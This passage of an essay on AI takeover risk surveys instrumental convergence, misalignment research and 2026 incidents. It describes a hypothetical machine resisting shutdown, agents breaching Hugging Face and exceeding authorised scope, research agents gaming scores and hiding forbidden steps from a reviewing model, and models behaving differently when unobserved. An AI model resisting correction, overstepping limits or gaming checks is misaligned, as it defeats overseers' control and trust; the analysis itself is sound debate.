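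Bostrom proposes a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and hedonium fills almost all the rest of the accessible universe, which by his count includes a hundred billion other galaxies. A strict utilitarian would refuse, because a galaxy full of hedonium contains far more pleasure than a galaxy full of people. A machine that was unsure which moral theory was true might accept, since sparing people would sacrifice only a tiny fraction of the possible pleasure and would avoid a terrible wrong if people have a right to live. Killing them would also be wrong on the person-affecting view. People who ask for a morally excellent machine would therefore be trusting it with their lives to choose the right moral theory.

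## Whether people can give a superintelligence its aims

People would not have to trust a machine's own choice of moral theory if they could decide its aims themselves. Chimpanzees had no control over what humans came to value, but AI companies choose the text that a model learns from and the behaviour that training rewards. They also test the model before release, and can retrain or delete it if they dislike the result. This difference is the strongest objection to the chimpanzee argument, because it could hold however large the gap in ability became. If a superintelligence gave people's interests enough weight, depending on it might be no worse than depending on a good pilot.

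Machines may also lack the drives that make humans dangerous. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper, suggests that superior alien minds might want to dominate us because they may well have evolved by natural selection. AI systems, by contrast, have never had to compete for food or mates.

The objection holds only if people can train a machine to have the aims they intend and can tell whether they have succeeded. A machine could also seek power without any inherited drive, because power was useful to it.

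### Why different aims lead to similar plans

Suppose a museum gives a machine the single aim of cataloguing as many beetles as possible over the next ten years. The machine can catalogue 100,000 a year, but at the end of each year there is a 10 per cent chance that the museum will switch it off to save money. If the machine does nothing to prevent this, it can expect to run for about six and a half years and catalogue about 651,000 beetles. If it could make sure that nobody switched it off, it would catalogue a million. Twice as many computers would double either figure. The machine would also have a reason to stop the museum from reassigning it to moths, because it would then stop cataloguing beetles. A machine that aimed to cure as many patients as possible would have the same reasons to protect itself and acquire computers, and this overlap between machines with different aims is called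 instrumental convergence.

The machine's behaviour would depend on its chance of resisting successfully as well as on its aim. Suppose the museum would switch it off immediately after any failed attempt to resist. Resisting would yield 200,000 beetles on average if the chance of success were 20 per cent, and 950,000 if it were 95 per cent. The machine would do better to cooperate in the first case and to resist in the second, with the switch at about 65 per cent. A museum that had watched a weak version cooperate for years would therefore have learned very little about what a stronger version with the same aim would do.

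The result changes if the machine also cares about permission. If it counted defying the museum as a loss equal to 400,000 beetles, resisting with a 95 per cent chance of success would be worth only 550,000 beetles, and it would cooperate. The result also changes if the task is small, because a machine with one drawer of beetles to catalogue by this evening would gain almost nothing by taking over other computers. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) therefore treat the argument as conditional in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. Whether resources or continued operation would help a system depends on its objective and constraints, so it does not follow that every capable AI must seek power.

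MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) replies that companies want machines for large tasks. It argues that a system can complete long and difficult work only if it keeps pursuing its goal despite obstacles, as the chess program Stockfish does when an opponent upsets its plan. Stockfish does this without feelings about winning. If MIRI is right, commercial demand will favour machines like the one in the museum, and safety will depend on whether training can also give them a lasting respect for permission.

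### The comparison with evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that it can. A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first use a procedure called gradient descent to adjust them until the model is good at predicting the next piece of a text, and then adjust them further so that it gives answers that graders rate highly. Nobody writes an aim into the model at either stage. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and in MIRI's essay, which both men reviewed, the argument runs roughly as follows:

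1. Training rewards behaviour, because developers have no way to reward an aim directly.
2. Many different aims would lead to the same good behaviour during training.
3. Training will probably produce one of those other aims instead of the intended one.
4. When the machine gains abilities and options that it lacked in training, its aims will lead to behaviour that nobody wanted.
5. By then it may be able to stop people from correcting it.

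Their main evidence for the third and fourth steps is human evolution. Our ancestors were selected only for passing on their genes, but they evolved a taste for sweet and fatty food, which was a good guide to nutrition at the time. On the Clearer Thinking podcast, Soares says that this small mismatch became a large one once people could invent Oreos and Doritos. Contraception is an even clearer case, since people use it to avoid reproducing, which is what natural selection favored.

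The second step is hard to dispute. A shop assistant who values honesty and one who fears the security camera will both refrain from stealing from the till. MIRI's earlier paper *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* also argues that behaviour leaves many details of a goal undetermined. But this alone does not make the intended aim unlikely. Infinitely many curves fit any set of measurements, yet scientists often draw one that predicts the next measurement well. The argument therefore depends heavily on the comparison with evolution.

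Critics of the analogy between evolution and AI training argue that training is far more direct. Pope (2023) points out in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that when a generation of animals dies, everything its members learned is lost, and natural selection has only slightly changed the balance of inherited traits. Gradient descent changes the model itself after each batch of examples and keeps the changes. Evolution also had no intentions, whereas a developer who notices a model lying can start training it on honest answers the same day.

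*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to the book on LessWrong, suggests selective breeding as a better comparison. People who bred dogs for friendliness mostly got friendly dogs, without knowing how a dog's brain works. But they had thousands of years and could always overpower a dog that bit them. They also got some behaviour they had not intended, such as border collies trying to herd children.

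Yudkowsky and Soares think that directness could even make matters worse. The instructions for building a human had to fit into about 750 megabytes of DNA, they write in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another supplement to the book. They suspect that making people genuinely friendly took fewer genes than giving them complete instructions for faking it. A model with billions of parameters has room for those instructions. If they are right, there is less reason to share Sutskever's hope that machines will come to feel empathy because it is efficient. But nobody has tested this explanation of human friendship, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that gradient descent also has some bias towards simple solutions.

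### Characters learned from human writing

Unlike evolution, language model training starts with a vast record of how people think and behave. Anthropic's "persona selection model" treats a language model as simulating a character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine what the system does. On this account, human writing is already full of considerate characters, so training only has to pick one out rather than create concern for people from nothing.

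Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a model can imitate friendliness without being friendly, just as it can predict what drunk people will say without becoming drunk. But the persona account is about which of the many characters a model can imitate ends up directing its actions. A model that can imitate both a nurse and a murderer is much safer if training reliably selects the nurse.

Amodei relies on this account in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He thinks people who don't build AI systems every day overestimate how well they can predict what the systems will do from tidy arguments. In his view, the usual case for inevitable disaster assumes that a model pursues one narrow goal with perfect consistency, but researchers have found models to be psychologically much more complex. Training can also teach a model how to do a task, so it does not have to work out every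 method from the goal alone. The museum's machine might learn to ask before taking more computers because asking was part of the job.

Amodei rejects the argument from first principles that misalignment is inevitable, or even probable, but he still considers it a serious risk. A model might behave like the rebellious machines in the science fiction it has read. It might decide that exterminating humanity was justified because people eat animals, or conclude that it was in a video game whose goal was to defeat all the other players. None of these would require the reasoning in the museum example. Anthropic tries to prevent them by training its models on a "constitution", a document that describes the character they should have and explains why. Amodei thought Anthropic could feasibly train Claude during 2026 to almost never go against the spirit of this document.

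Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, complains that Amodei appeals to his own experience when he should give a concrete reason to think instrumental convergence will fail, and fail in ways that benefit people. Amodei does offer one reason, the personas, but his evidence comes from models that people can still inspect and retrain. He also expects models to become more coherent over long periods as they take on longer tasks, which would make them more like the museum's machine.

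### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model on one kind of behaviour can change the rest of its character. Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure computer code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. The result supports Yudkowsky and Soares's point that developers don't simply get what they train for, since nobody had trained the model to give those answers. But the answers resembled those of a human villain, which fits the persona account better than the idea that the model had a strange new aim and had only appeared to behave well.

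Researchers have since found signs of such characters inside the models. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared OpenAI models before and after harmful training. They used sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. The feature that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour corresponded to a toxic persona. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied four openly available models. Strengthening single features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, and adjusting features in misaligned models brought the rate almost back to normal. The team also searched a million web documents for the features' origins and repeatedly found stories about villains and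 domination.

Wang and colleagues restored good behaviour with just a few hundred harmless examples, but Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that such fixes can leave some of the problem hidden. They asked models ordinary questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and then asked similar questions with a reminder of the harmful training. For models trained on insecure code, the reminder could be a request to format the answer as code.

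| Training | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | Misaligned answers, with a reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes, of which 20% were poisonous fish dishes (GPT-4o) | 0% | 1.4–8.7% on three sea-themed questions |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless conversation (GPT-4o) | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| The same mixture (GPT-4.1) | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless conversations (GPT-4o) | near zero | 0.41% |
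| Insecure code that users requested for teaching (GPT-4.1) | near zero | 7.1% |

Following the harmful training with harmless training worked best, and removed nearly all the misbehaviour even with a reminder. The mixtures are more worrying, because any bad examples in a company's real training data would also be mixed with a great many good ones. Every model in the table would have passed a standard test.

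Another remedy, called inoculation prompting, changes what the bad behaviour implies about the model. Amodei describes an experiment in which Anthropic told Claude not to cheat but trained it in environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, and then began to misbehave in other ways, as if it had decided that it was a bad person. The wider misbehaviour stopped when Anthropic instead told Claude to cheat whenever it could, explaining that this would help the company understand its training environments.

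Dubiński and colleagues tested inoculation with 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time when a question used the same special format as those answers. The researchers then trained ten models with an added instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Without the instruction, seven of them called themselves Hitler at most 1 per cent of the time. When the researchers put it back, the rate rose to nearly 100 per cent. Some models also called themselves Hitler when told never to adopt unexpected characters. Anthropic's training probably carries less of this risk, because its models learn from their own answers. In another experiment, training a model on its own answers cut misaligned answers from 21.6 to 11.6 per cent when the original instruction was present.

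The percentages in this research are less reliable than they look. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that one apparently instant cure for misalignment worked largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the researchers made the lengths equal, they could repeatedly make the same models misaligned and then aligned again. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate of misalignment changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and says the cause of the effect is still contested. Optimists can take this to mean that the models never acquired a lasting evil character. But if good behaviour is equally sensitive to such details, developers have not reliably given the models good aims either.

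### Machines that do alignment research

Developers may be able to use AI to find better remedies. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten problems, including deception, flattery and obedience to hidden instructions. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour, and used the scores to improve their next proposal. They could not train on the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected methods that made the small model noticeably worse at general tasks.

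On all ten problems, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. On all seven problems they covered, the agents' best method beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea did not help. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

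Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was unequal. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably inflated its score. Chen and colleagues also chose problems that existing tests could measure, which they say makes the work safer to automate than research in which people must judge the answer themselves. Even so, they caught the agents cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, and others hid a forbidden step from the program that reviewed their code. The reviewing program was also based on Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have missed tricks that a different model would have caught.

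MIRI considers it unsound to use unaligned AI to align a superintelligence. The study does not refute this, because it concerned known failures that existing tests could measure, in models far less capable than a superintelligence. It does weaken the claim that alignment must fall ever further behind, since the progress that makes models more dangerous may also speed up safety work, at least where people can measure success.

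### What the incidents of 2026 suggest about motives

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Judging by what they did and wrote, the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring worked. METR found this a better explanation than that they were trying to steal the answers.

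The incident is closer to the museum example than a laboratory experiment on villainous characters is. Nothing in METR's account suggests that the agents hated anyone or wanted to rule. A high score was useful to them, knowing how the scoring worked would help them get one, and someone else's computers were in the way. But they were pursuing a short-term aim within a test, and OpenAI contained them once it found out. The attack is good evidence that capable systems can treat a boundary as an obstacle, but weak evidence that they have lasting ambitions of their own.

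An AI model that breaks into a computer does not always have bad aims. Anthropic disclosed in the same month that its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Anthropic had set up those evaluations incorrectly, so a model could have caused harm while trying to do roughly what the company had asked.

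The developers' latest risk assessments are clearer about what models can do than about what they are inclined to do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) classes GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cyber ability. Britain's AI Security Institute tested inclination more directly. An early version of Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs without being asked to, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. OpenAI's protective filters were off, so these rates do not apply to the public version, but they suggest that a more capable model can be worse at respecting limits.

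OpenAI then withheld Astra's successor. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says that GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, and that the company dropped plans to release it to the public in October. Optimists can point out that OpenAI found the fault in testing and acted on it, at a commercial cost. But one of the richest AI developers had failed to give its newest model the fairly simple aim of doing only what it was permitted to do in time for its planned release.

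### From systems people can check to systems they cannot

All this evidence comes from models that people could test, correct or shut down. MIRI's essay *The Problem* argues that the real difficulty comes with the first system able to take over, because people cannot learn from a mistake that kills them. In the LessWrong discussion of the essay, one participant compares this to raising a dragon. The lessons you learn while it is a baby protect your city only if they still apply when it is strong enough to defeat your army. Another replies that a difference between two situations does not make failure likely, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. In this participant's view, pessimists have to explain why the ability to take over would make a safe system dangerous.

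The first participant imagines two dozen differences between the two situations. Observant researchers see early signs of twelve and foresee another six, which leaves six that surprise them. The danger depends on how likely each surprise is to be fatal. If the surprises were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance of being fatal, people would survive all six about 53 per cent of the time. If each had a 1 per cent chance, they would survive about 94 per cent of the time. Nobody knows which figure is closer, and the surprises may not be independent.

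Deception is the strongest reason to expect the lessons not to carry over. Until it became powerful, the museum's machine would look as cooperative as one that meant well, but only the museum's machine would have a reason to behave differently afterwards. Models have already begun to notice when people are testing them. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised Anthropic's evaluations, and that another model behaved worse when researchers altered its internal activity to make it believe it was not being evaluated. As models get better at recognising tests, good behaviour in a test becomes weaker evidence that they mean well.

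Findings about how training works probably apply to later systems better than test scores do. If those systems also learn from human writing, harmful examples may continue to strengthen harmful characters, and good examples good ones. Amodei hopes that people will also be able to look inside a model and find faults that don't show in its behaviour. MIRI objects that models have no separate parts for badness, because the planning that makes a machine dangerous also makes it useful. Researchers found the persona features and used them to change behaviour, which counts against the broadest version of this objection. But *An Emergent Mirage* found only limited evidence of stable internal signs of misalignment, and a machine that valued something else above people, without malice, might have no villainous persona to detect.

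Eventually, people may be unable to judge a machine's work even when they can see all of it. They might then use somewhat weaker machines, which they trust more, to check the stronger ones. Chen and colleagues' study used tests that people had chosen in advance to determine whether a method worked. If machines also had to write the tests, a checker that gave slightly too much weight to high scores could approve a successor with the same fault, and no one would have an independent result to check that approval against.

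## Whether an indifferent superintelligence would leave people unharmed

If those checks failed and a superintelligence that cared nothing for people took control of the world, its indifference alone would not determine whether anyone survived. Most people are indifferent to the moss on their roofs, and they leave it alone until they want to mend the tiles. Optimists argue that a superintelligence would have to give up very little to spare people, so even slight concern for them might be enough. They also argue that people could protect themselves through trade or law, but that would require people to keep some power, whereas slight concern might save them even if they had none.

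### The price of sparing Earth

The solar system is so large that a superintelligence might seem to have no need of Earth. Sunlight gives a simple measure of what it would give up by leaving Earth alone. The Sun shines equally in all directions, so at Earth's distance, d, its light covers a sphere with an area of 4πd². Earth blocks a disc with an area of πr², where r is its radius. Earth's share of the light is therefore:

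πr² ÷ 4πd² = r² ÷ 4d²

Earth has a radius of 6.4 million metres and is 150 billion metres from the Sun, so it intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. A machine could surround the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), leave a gap for the light that reaches Earth, and still collect nearly all the rest.

Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, replies that a superintelligence would need a reason to spare Earth's sunlight, however little it gave up by doing so. The businessman Bernard Arnault had about $170 billion at the time, and $77 is the same share of his fortune as Earth's sunlight is of the Sun's output. He could easily afford to send a stranger $77, but he would need a reason to. Even if he gave money away at random, $77 at a time, he would run out after 2.2 billion gifts, and there are far more possible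 gifts than that. Yudkowsky adds that if a machine did care about people, the size of the solar system would hardly matter. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, which is less than a hundred-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growing their food would take much more, because crops waste most of the light that falls on them, but Earth already receives enough.

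A machine that did not pursue its goals persistently might take a few gigawatts and stop. Yudkowsky shares MIRI's view that commercial demand will favour persistent machines, and cites a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model. The program o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a control system the testers had mistakenly left exposed, and used it to start a new copy of the program with a command to print the secret it was looking for. This is evidence of persistence, but o1's task ended when it had the secret. A machine would try to capture all the Sun's light only if it had a goal that more energy would always serve.

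Yudkowsky thinks a machine with many goals is likely to have at least one insatiable goal. If it had a hundred independent goals, each with a 3 per cent chance of being insatiable (an invented figure), the chance that at least one was insatiable would be about 95 per cent.

Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, gives two further reasons for an indifferent machine to kill people. It could take both the Sun's energy and the energy stored in living things, as long as each source yielded more energy than collecting it used. And people who had built one superintelligence might build another, which could become a rival. One participant in the discussion replied that a machine could prevent this with little energy, since several superintelligent guards for each person would not need much more energy than the person does.

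A gap in a Dyson sphere would also be useless if the machine dismantled the Sun. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, and that a computer's theoretical maximum speed depends on its mass and energy. A machine that wanted to spare people could then light Earth artificially, but that would take extra work rather than just leaving something alone.

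By delaying, the machine might lose more than sunlight. The expansion of the universe carries some galaxies permanently out of reach every year, so a machine that wanted to use as many as possible would set out early. Building at full speed could make Earth too hot for people, and keeping them alive would mean building more slowly or protecting them from the heat. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who replied to Soares at length, guesses that this would delay the machine by about a month. Assuming the reachable universe shrinks by one part in five billion a year, a month's delay would put about one part in 60 billion of it out of reach. That loss is tiny, but the machine would have to be willing to accept it, and people in this scenario have no power to make it do so.

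### Whether slight concern would be enough

Christiano argues that a machine would gain so little by killing everyone that even its slightest preference about people would matter more. In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he guesses that the gain would be between a billionth and a trillionth of the machine's resources. A trillionth of humanity's annual income is about $100, and people spend much more than that on treating fictional characters well and on respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. Christiano expects training to produce messy preferences, and he knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would justify confidence that a machine would not care about people at all.

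The calculation about insatiable goals also supports his case. If a machine had a hundred independent preferences, each with a 3 per cent chance of including some concern for people, it would probably care about people at least a little. The more varied a machine's preferences are, the harder it is to believe that one of them must be insatiable but none could include concern for people.

Soares grants that a machine might well care slightly about something resembling people, but he expects it to build an improved imitation instead of keeping the originals. He thinks humans might similarly preserve nature but redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffer. Someone can also care about how chickens live without wanting chickens to exist. A commenter on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, another of Soares's essays, would give up a large share of their own resources to end factory farming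 but would not mind a future with no chickens.

Christiano replied that people who wanted to help a weaker species, and could talk to it, would normally ask what it wanted and try something else if it objected. Soares worried that a machine could ruin people even by granting their wishes, just as some teenagers would commit themselves permanently to a foolish philosophy if they could. Christiano's reply works if the machine cares about what people want, but not if it cares only about the sound of human laughter, because it could record the sound and would then no longer need people.

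A machine could also be slightly cruel. Another commenter asked why a machine that was a trillionth kind could not also take a trillionth as much enjoyment in its enemies' suffering, and thought a quick death might be preferable. Christiano accepted that a machine's preferences about people could conflict with people's own preferences. He objected only to the prediction that it would kill them for a minuscule gain out of indifference.

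Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50 per cent. He thought war between AI systems was the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover. Delaying a few days to spare people could make one machine lose the war, even if the delay hardly mattered to the machines as a group. Weak systems might also kill people because they could not win otherwise, and a machine might turn Earth into something else, such as a data centre. Soares expected one machine to win too quickly for a long fight over resources.

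In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates these dangers separately. He assumes that misaligned machines have already seized effectively all power, so he is not estimating how likely a takeover is. He counts someone as dead if a machine changes them into a very different person without their consent, for instance by rewiring their brain to approve of it.

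| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | a further 10% chance that a large share of people die |
| Machines that want to kill people or drastically alter them | 4% | a further 4% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if expansion does not cause extinction | about 25% of people on average |

Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction at about 25 per cent, allowing for overlap. If humanity avoids extinction, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die on average. The expected share of people killed is therefore 0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35), or about half.

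The figure for industrial expansion depends mostly on whether the machines have some small reason to keep people alive, which Greenblatt thinks is 85 per cent likely. A machine might care about people, or it might expect a reward for sparing them. Aliens it met later might value human survival and reward the machine for it. The machine might also act on a guess about what distant beings would do in return, without ever communicating with them, which philosophers call acausal trade. Christiano mentions a related possibility, that people could run simulations in which a machine wrongly believes it has won, and reward it there if it behaves kindly. If sparing people takes a billionth of a machine's resources, and doing so brings even a one-in-a-million chance of doubling those resources, the expected gain is a thousand times what the machine gives up. Soares finds such arguments implausible.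 They also depend on the machine's decision theory and on beings that nobody has observed.

A small reason to spare people would not always be enough. An impatient machine might discount the future so heavily that even a short delay seemed a large loss. If it valued everything 10 per cent less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would lose it about 0.8 per cent of what it wanted, millions of times more than a billionth. Competing machines might be unable to agree to slow down together. Greenblatt also thinks a machine might never get round to saving people, as human organisations rarely attend to very small priorities that need few resources and are unrelated to their main work. He puts the chance of failure from all these causes at about 20 per cent, which leaves roughly a 70 per cent chance that small reasons exist and are sufficient (0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68).

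A reader who accepted the argument's structure put the chance that the machines would care even slightly at only 10 to 15 per cent. Using 12 per cent instead of 85 in Greenblatt's calculation cuts the result from 70 per cent to about 10. Greenblatt has also changed his own estimates. In 2023 he first put the chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 per cent of people at 50 per cent, then at about a third, and in a later edit at 20 per cent. In the notes, the chance of extinction alone is 25 per cent. Nobody has data on takeovers, so these figures are most useful for showing which assumption matters.

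They also suggest that a machine with overwhelming power could be safer for people than one that had only just won control, because the less secure machine might kill people to avoid losing it. A secure machine could act on even slight concern for people. But people might survive without keeping Earth. Greenblatt thinks a machine could preserve the planet using less than a billionth of its resources, keep people in shelters using less than that, and run simulations of their minds using perhaps a trillionth. A machine that cared little enough might choose the simulations because they would use the fewest resources.

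### What people could sell

People might not need the machine's concern if it wanted to buy something from them. The economic principle of comparative advantage shows that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose a machine and a person can each design chips or inspect them:

| | Designs per hour | Inspections per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 50 |
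| Person | 1 | 2 |

The machine is much better at both jobs, but it gives up two designs for every inspection it makes, while the person gives up only half a design. Both therefore gain if they trade one design for each inspection. In an eight-hour day, the person would make 16 inspections and receive 16 designs, twice as many as she could have produced herself. The machine would give her 16 designs in exchange for inspections that would have kept it from producing 32.

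The principle does not guarantee that the person can live on her wage. The machine would never give her more than 32 designs a day, because it could do all 16 inspections itself in the roughly 19 minutes it needs to make that many designs. Suppose the land and energy that keep her alive could instead run another machine for half an hour a day. That machine could do all her work and still have time to produce 18 designs. Whoever controlled the land and wanted only designs and inspections would get more by letting her starve.

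Yudkowsky makes this objection without disputing the arithmetic of comparative advantage. The usual example assumes that both parties continue to exist and keep their own land and labour. Horses could still pull carts after lorries arrived, but their work was no longer always worth the cost of their hay. When Europeans reached the Americas, the land was sometimes worth more to them than anything its inhabitants could have made on it. A superintelligence could similarly gain more from Earth's sunlight than from anything people could produce with it.

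Grace (2023) argues in *We don't trade with ants* that ants could do a lot of useful work for people, and that we don't hire them because they would not understand the offer. This answers people who dismiss the idea of trade with a superintelligence by saying that humans don't trade with ants. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost about $3 in sugar. Grace estimates that for $5 a day they could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean, since a colony of meat ants can strip about 70 grams a day from a carcass and the floor might collect 50 grams of crumbs. Ants would be even more useful inside pipes, where people cannot reach. People could not get any of this work from ants by force.

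A superintelligence could talk to us, so communication would not be an obstacle to trade. Grace points out that even creatures without special skills can offer to get out of the way. If ants understood that we would give them a plate of honey in the garden for leaving the kitchen, both sides would gain. People could similarly offer to leave a valley that a machine wanted. But Grace concedes that at some point people will be less useful to AI systems than ants could be to us. Soares thinks a sufficiently capable machine would rather take a person apart and use the material to make a better trading partner.

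Chimpanzees, like ants, cannot make agreements with people. Some have learned to exchange tokens for food in laboratories, but none can promise a mining company to stay off its road if the company leaves the next valley alone. The chimpanzee argument therefore overlooks a real human advantage, the ability to negotiate. That advantage may not be decisive. Native American nations negotiated hundreds of treaties with the United States, which broke many of them when settlers wanted the land. Trade protects the weaker party only while the stronger one finds trading easier than taking or replacing what the weaker one has.

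### Rights to property and contract

A promise that courts enforce can be more reliable than one that rests on goodwill. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein propose letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue those who injure them. They propose these rights to protect humans, whether or not the systems can feel. The proposal concerns systems that are at least as capable as people, can plan strategically and have goals that differ somewhat from their owners'.

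Under present law, such a system belongs to the company that made it. A company whose system shares 40 per cent of its goals would prefer one that shares 80 per cent, so it has reason to delete or retrain the first. Like the museum's beetle-cataloguing machine, the system has reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side can attack the other, trying to disable or destroy it permanently, or leave it in peace. Invented numbers can show the structure, with the humans' payoff first in each pair:

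| | Machines keep the peace | Machines attack |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Humans attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the machines keep the peace, humans get 4 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If the machines attack, humans get 1 by fighting back and 0 otherwise. The machines face the same payoffs, so each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and get 1 each, although mutual peace would have given them 3 each.

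Threatening to punish the machines would change little, since a machine that already expects deletion has almost nothing to lose. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be switched off would be enough. People could not credibly promise to respect that right as the machines grew more capable, and the right would mostly help one side at the other's expense. In the table, mutual peace produces six points in total, but each side would need at least four to have no incentive to attack, so no division of the six would give both sides enough.

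Trade can increase the total benefit to both sides. Machines might supply a cure for a cancer in return for computing power, then make another bargain the following month. Suppose all such future bargains would be worth 10 points to each side, and that war would end them. Mutual peace would then be worth 13 to each side, while attacking a peaceful opponent would still be worth only 4. War would remain possible, because a side certain of being attacked would still do better to fight. But with these numbers, keeping the peace is the better choice for any side that thinks the other is more than 10 per cent likely to do the same.

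No court could enforce a contract in which humans and machines promised not to destroy each other, because the victims could not sue afterwards. Salib and Goldstein rely instead on a vast number of ordinary contracts, each small enough for a court to enforce. The machines would need property rights to keep what they earned. Companies already have these rights, although they are not human and their goals often conflict with people's. A machine that owned property would also have something to lose, so the threat of a fine could deter it from fraud or violence.

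These rights could also help a hostile machine grow rich and prepare an attack. Salib and Goldstein think this danger is smaller than it looks, because the same rights would give the machine a reason to stay peaceful. That reason lasts only while people have something worth buying. In the table, the machines gain more by attacking a peaceful humanity unless future trade is worth more than one point to them. Salib and Goldstein expect people to keep a comparative advantage for longer than many suppose, since a machine's time might become too valuable to spend on lesser tasks. But if another machine could do those tasks with the resources that keep a person alive, as in the inspection example, comparative advantage would not make peace more profitable than taking those resources.

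A superintelligence would change the other payoffs as well. If people could not hurt it, it would lose nothing by ignoring their attack, and if it could win a war undamaged, it would have little reason to fear one. The proposal works best while each side can seriously harm the other and courts can force either to pay its debts. It could reduce the danger from the first systems capable of fighting people, but it offers much less protection against a superintelligence strong enough to ignore the courts.

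While the courts could still enforce their rulings, people's property might protect them better than their work. The person in the inspection example could live on the land that fed her, however little her labour was worth, if the law prevented anyone from taking it. If she owned twice as much land, she could rent half of it to a machine for up to 50 designs a day, more than she could earn as an inspector. But billions of people own no land and would need a share of the income from other people's property or from the machines.

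## What could happen to the natural environment

Owning land protects a person only while the land can grow food, which depends on conditions no landowner controls. People and crops need liquid water, oxygen and temperatures within a narrow range. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) gathers estimates of how much warming life on Earth could withstand. A rapid rise of about 6°C might make ecosystems collapse worldwide, because species depend on one another. With a rise of 12°C, heat stress could make large areas uninhabitable for placental mammals, including humans. With a rise of about 42°C, so much water vapour would reach the upper atmosphere that the planet could lose its oceans to space.

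Machines need far less from the natural environment than humans do. Oxygen and moisture corrode metal, and spacecraft work for decades in a vacuum. Many industrial chips can run at 85°C, which is hot enough to kill any crop. Heat still makes machines harder to cool, and the minimum energy a computer needs to erase a bit of information rises in proportion to its absolute temperature. But warming Earth from today's average of 15°C to an average of 69°C would raise that minimum by only about 19 per cent. A superintelligence would therefore have some reason of its own to keep Earth cool, but a much weaker one than ours.

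Price and Tallinn warned in The Conversation that machines might not care about life or a sustainable environment. Obedient machines could do as much environmental damage if their owners wanted enough economic growth. Most people like forests and a stable climate, but humans have already cleared much of the chimpanzees' habitat and warmed the planet by well over 1°C.

### How much heat Earth could take

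Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, even if its source emits no carbon dioxide. Balbi and Lingam put this waste heat at about 0.04 watts per square metre of Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 watts of extra heating from greenhouse gases. Waste heat is a minor problem today because people use only about 20 terawatts of power, while Earth absorbs roughly 120,000 terawatts of sunlight.

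A warmer planet radiates more heat into space, in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. If q is waste heat as a fraction of absorbed sunlight, and the average surface temperature is now 288 kelvin, Balbi and Lingam's model gives:

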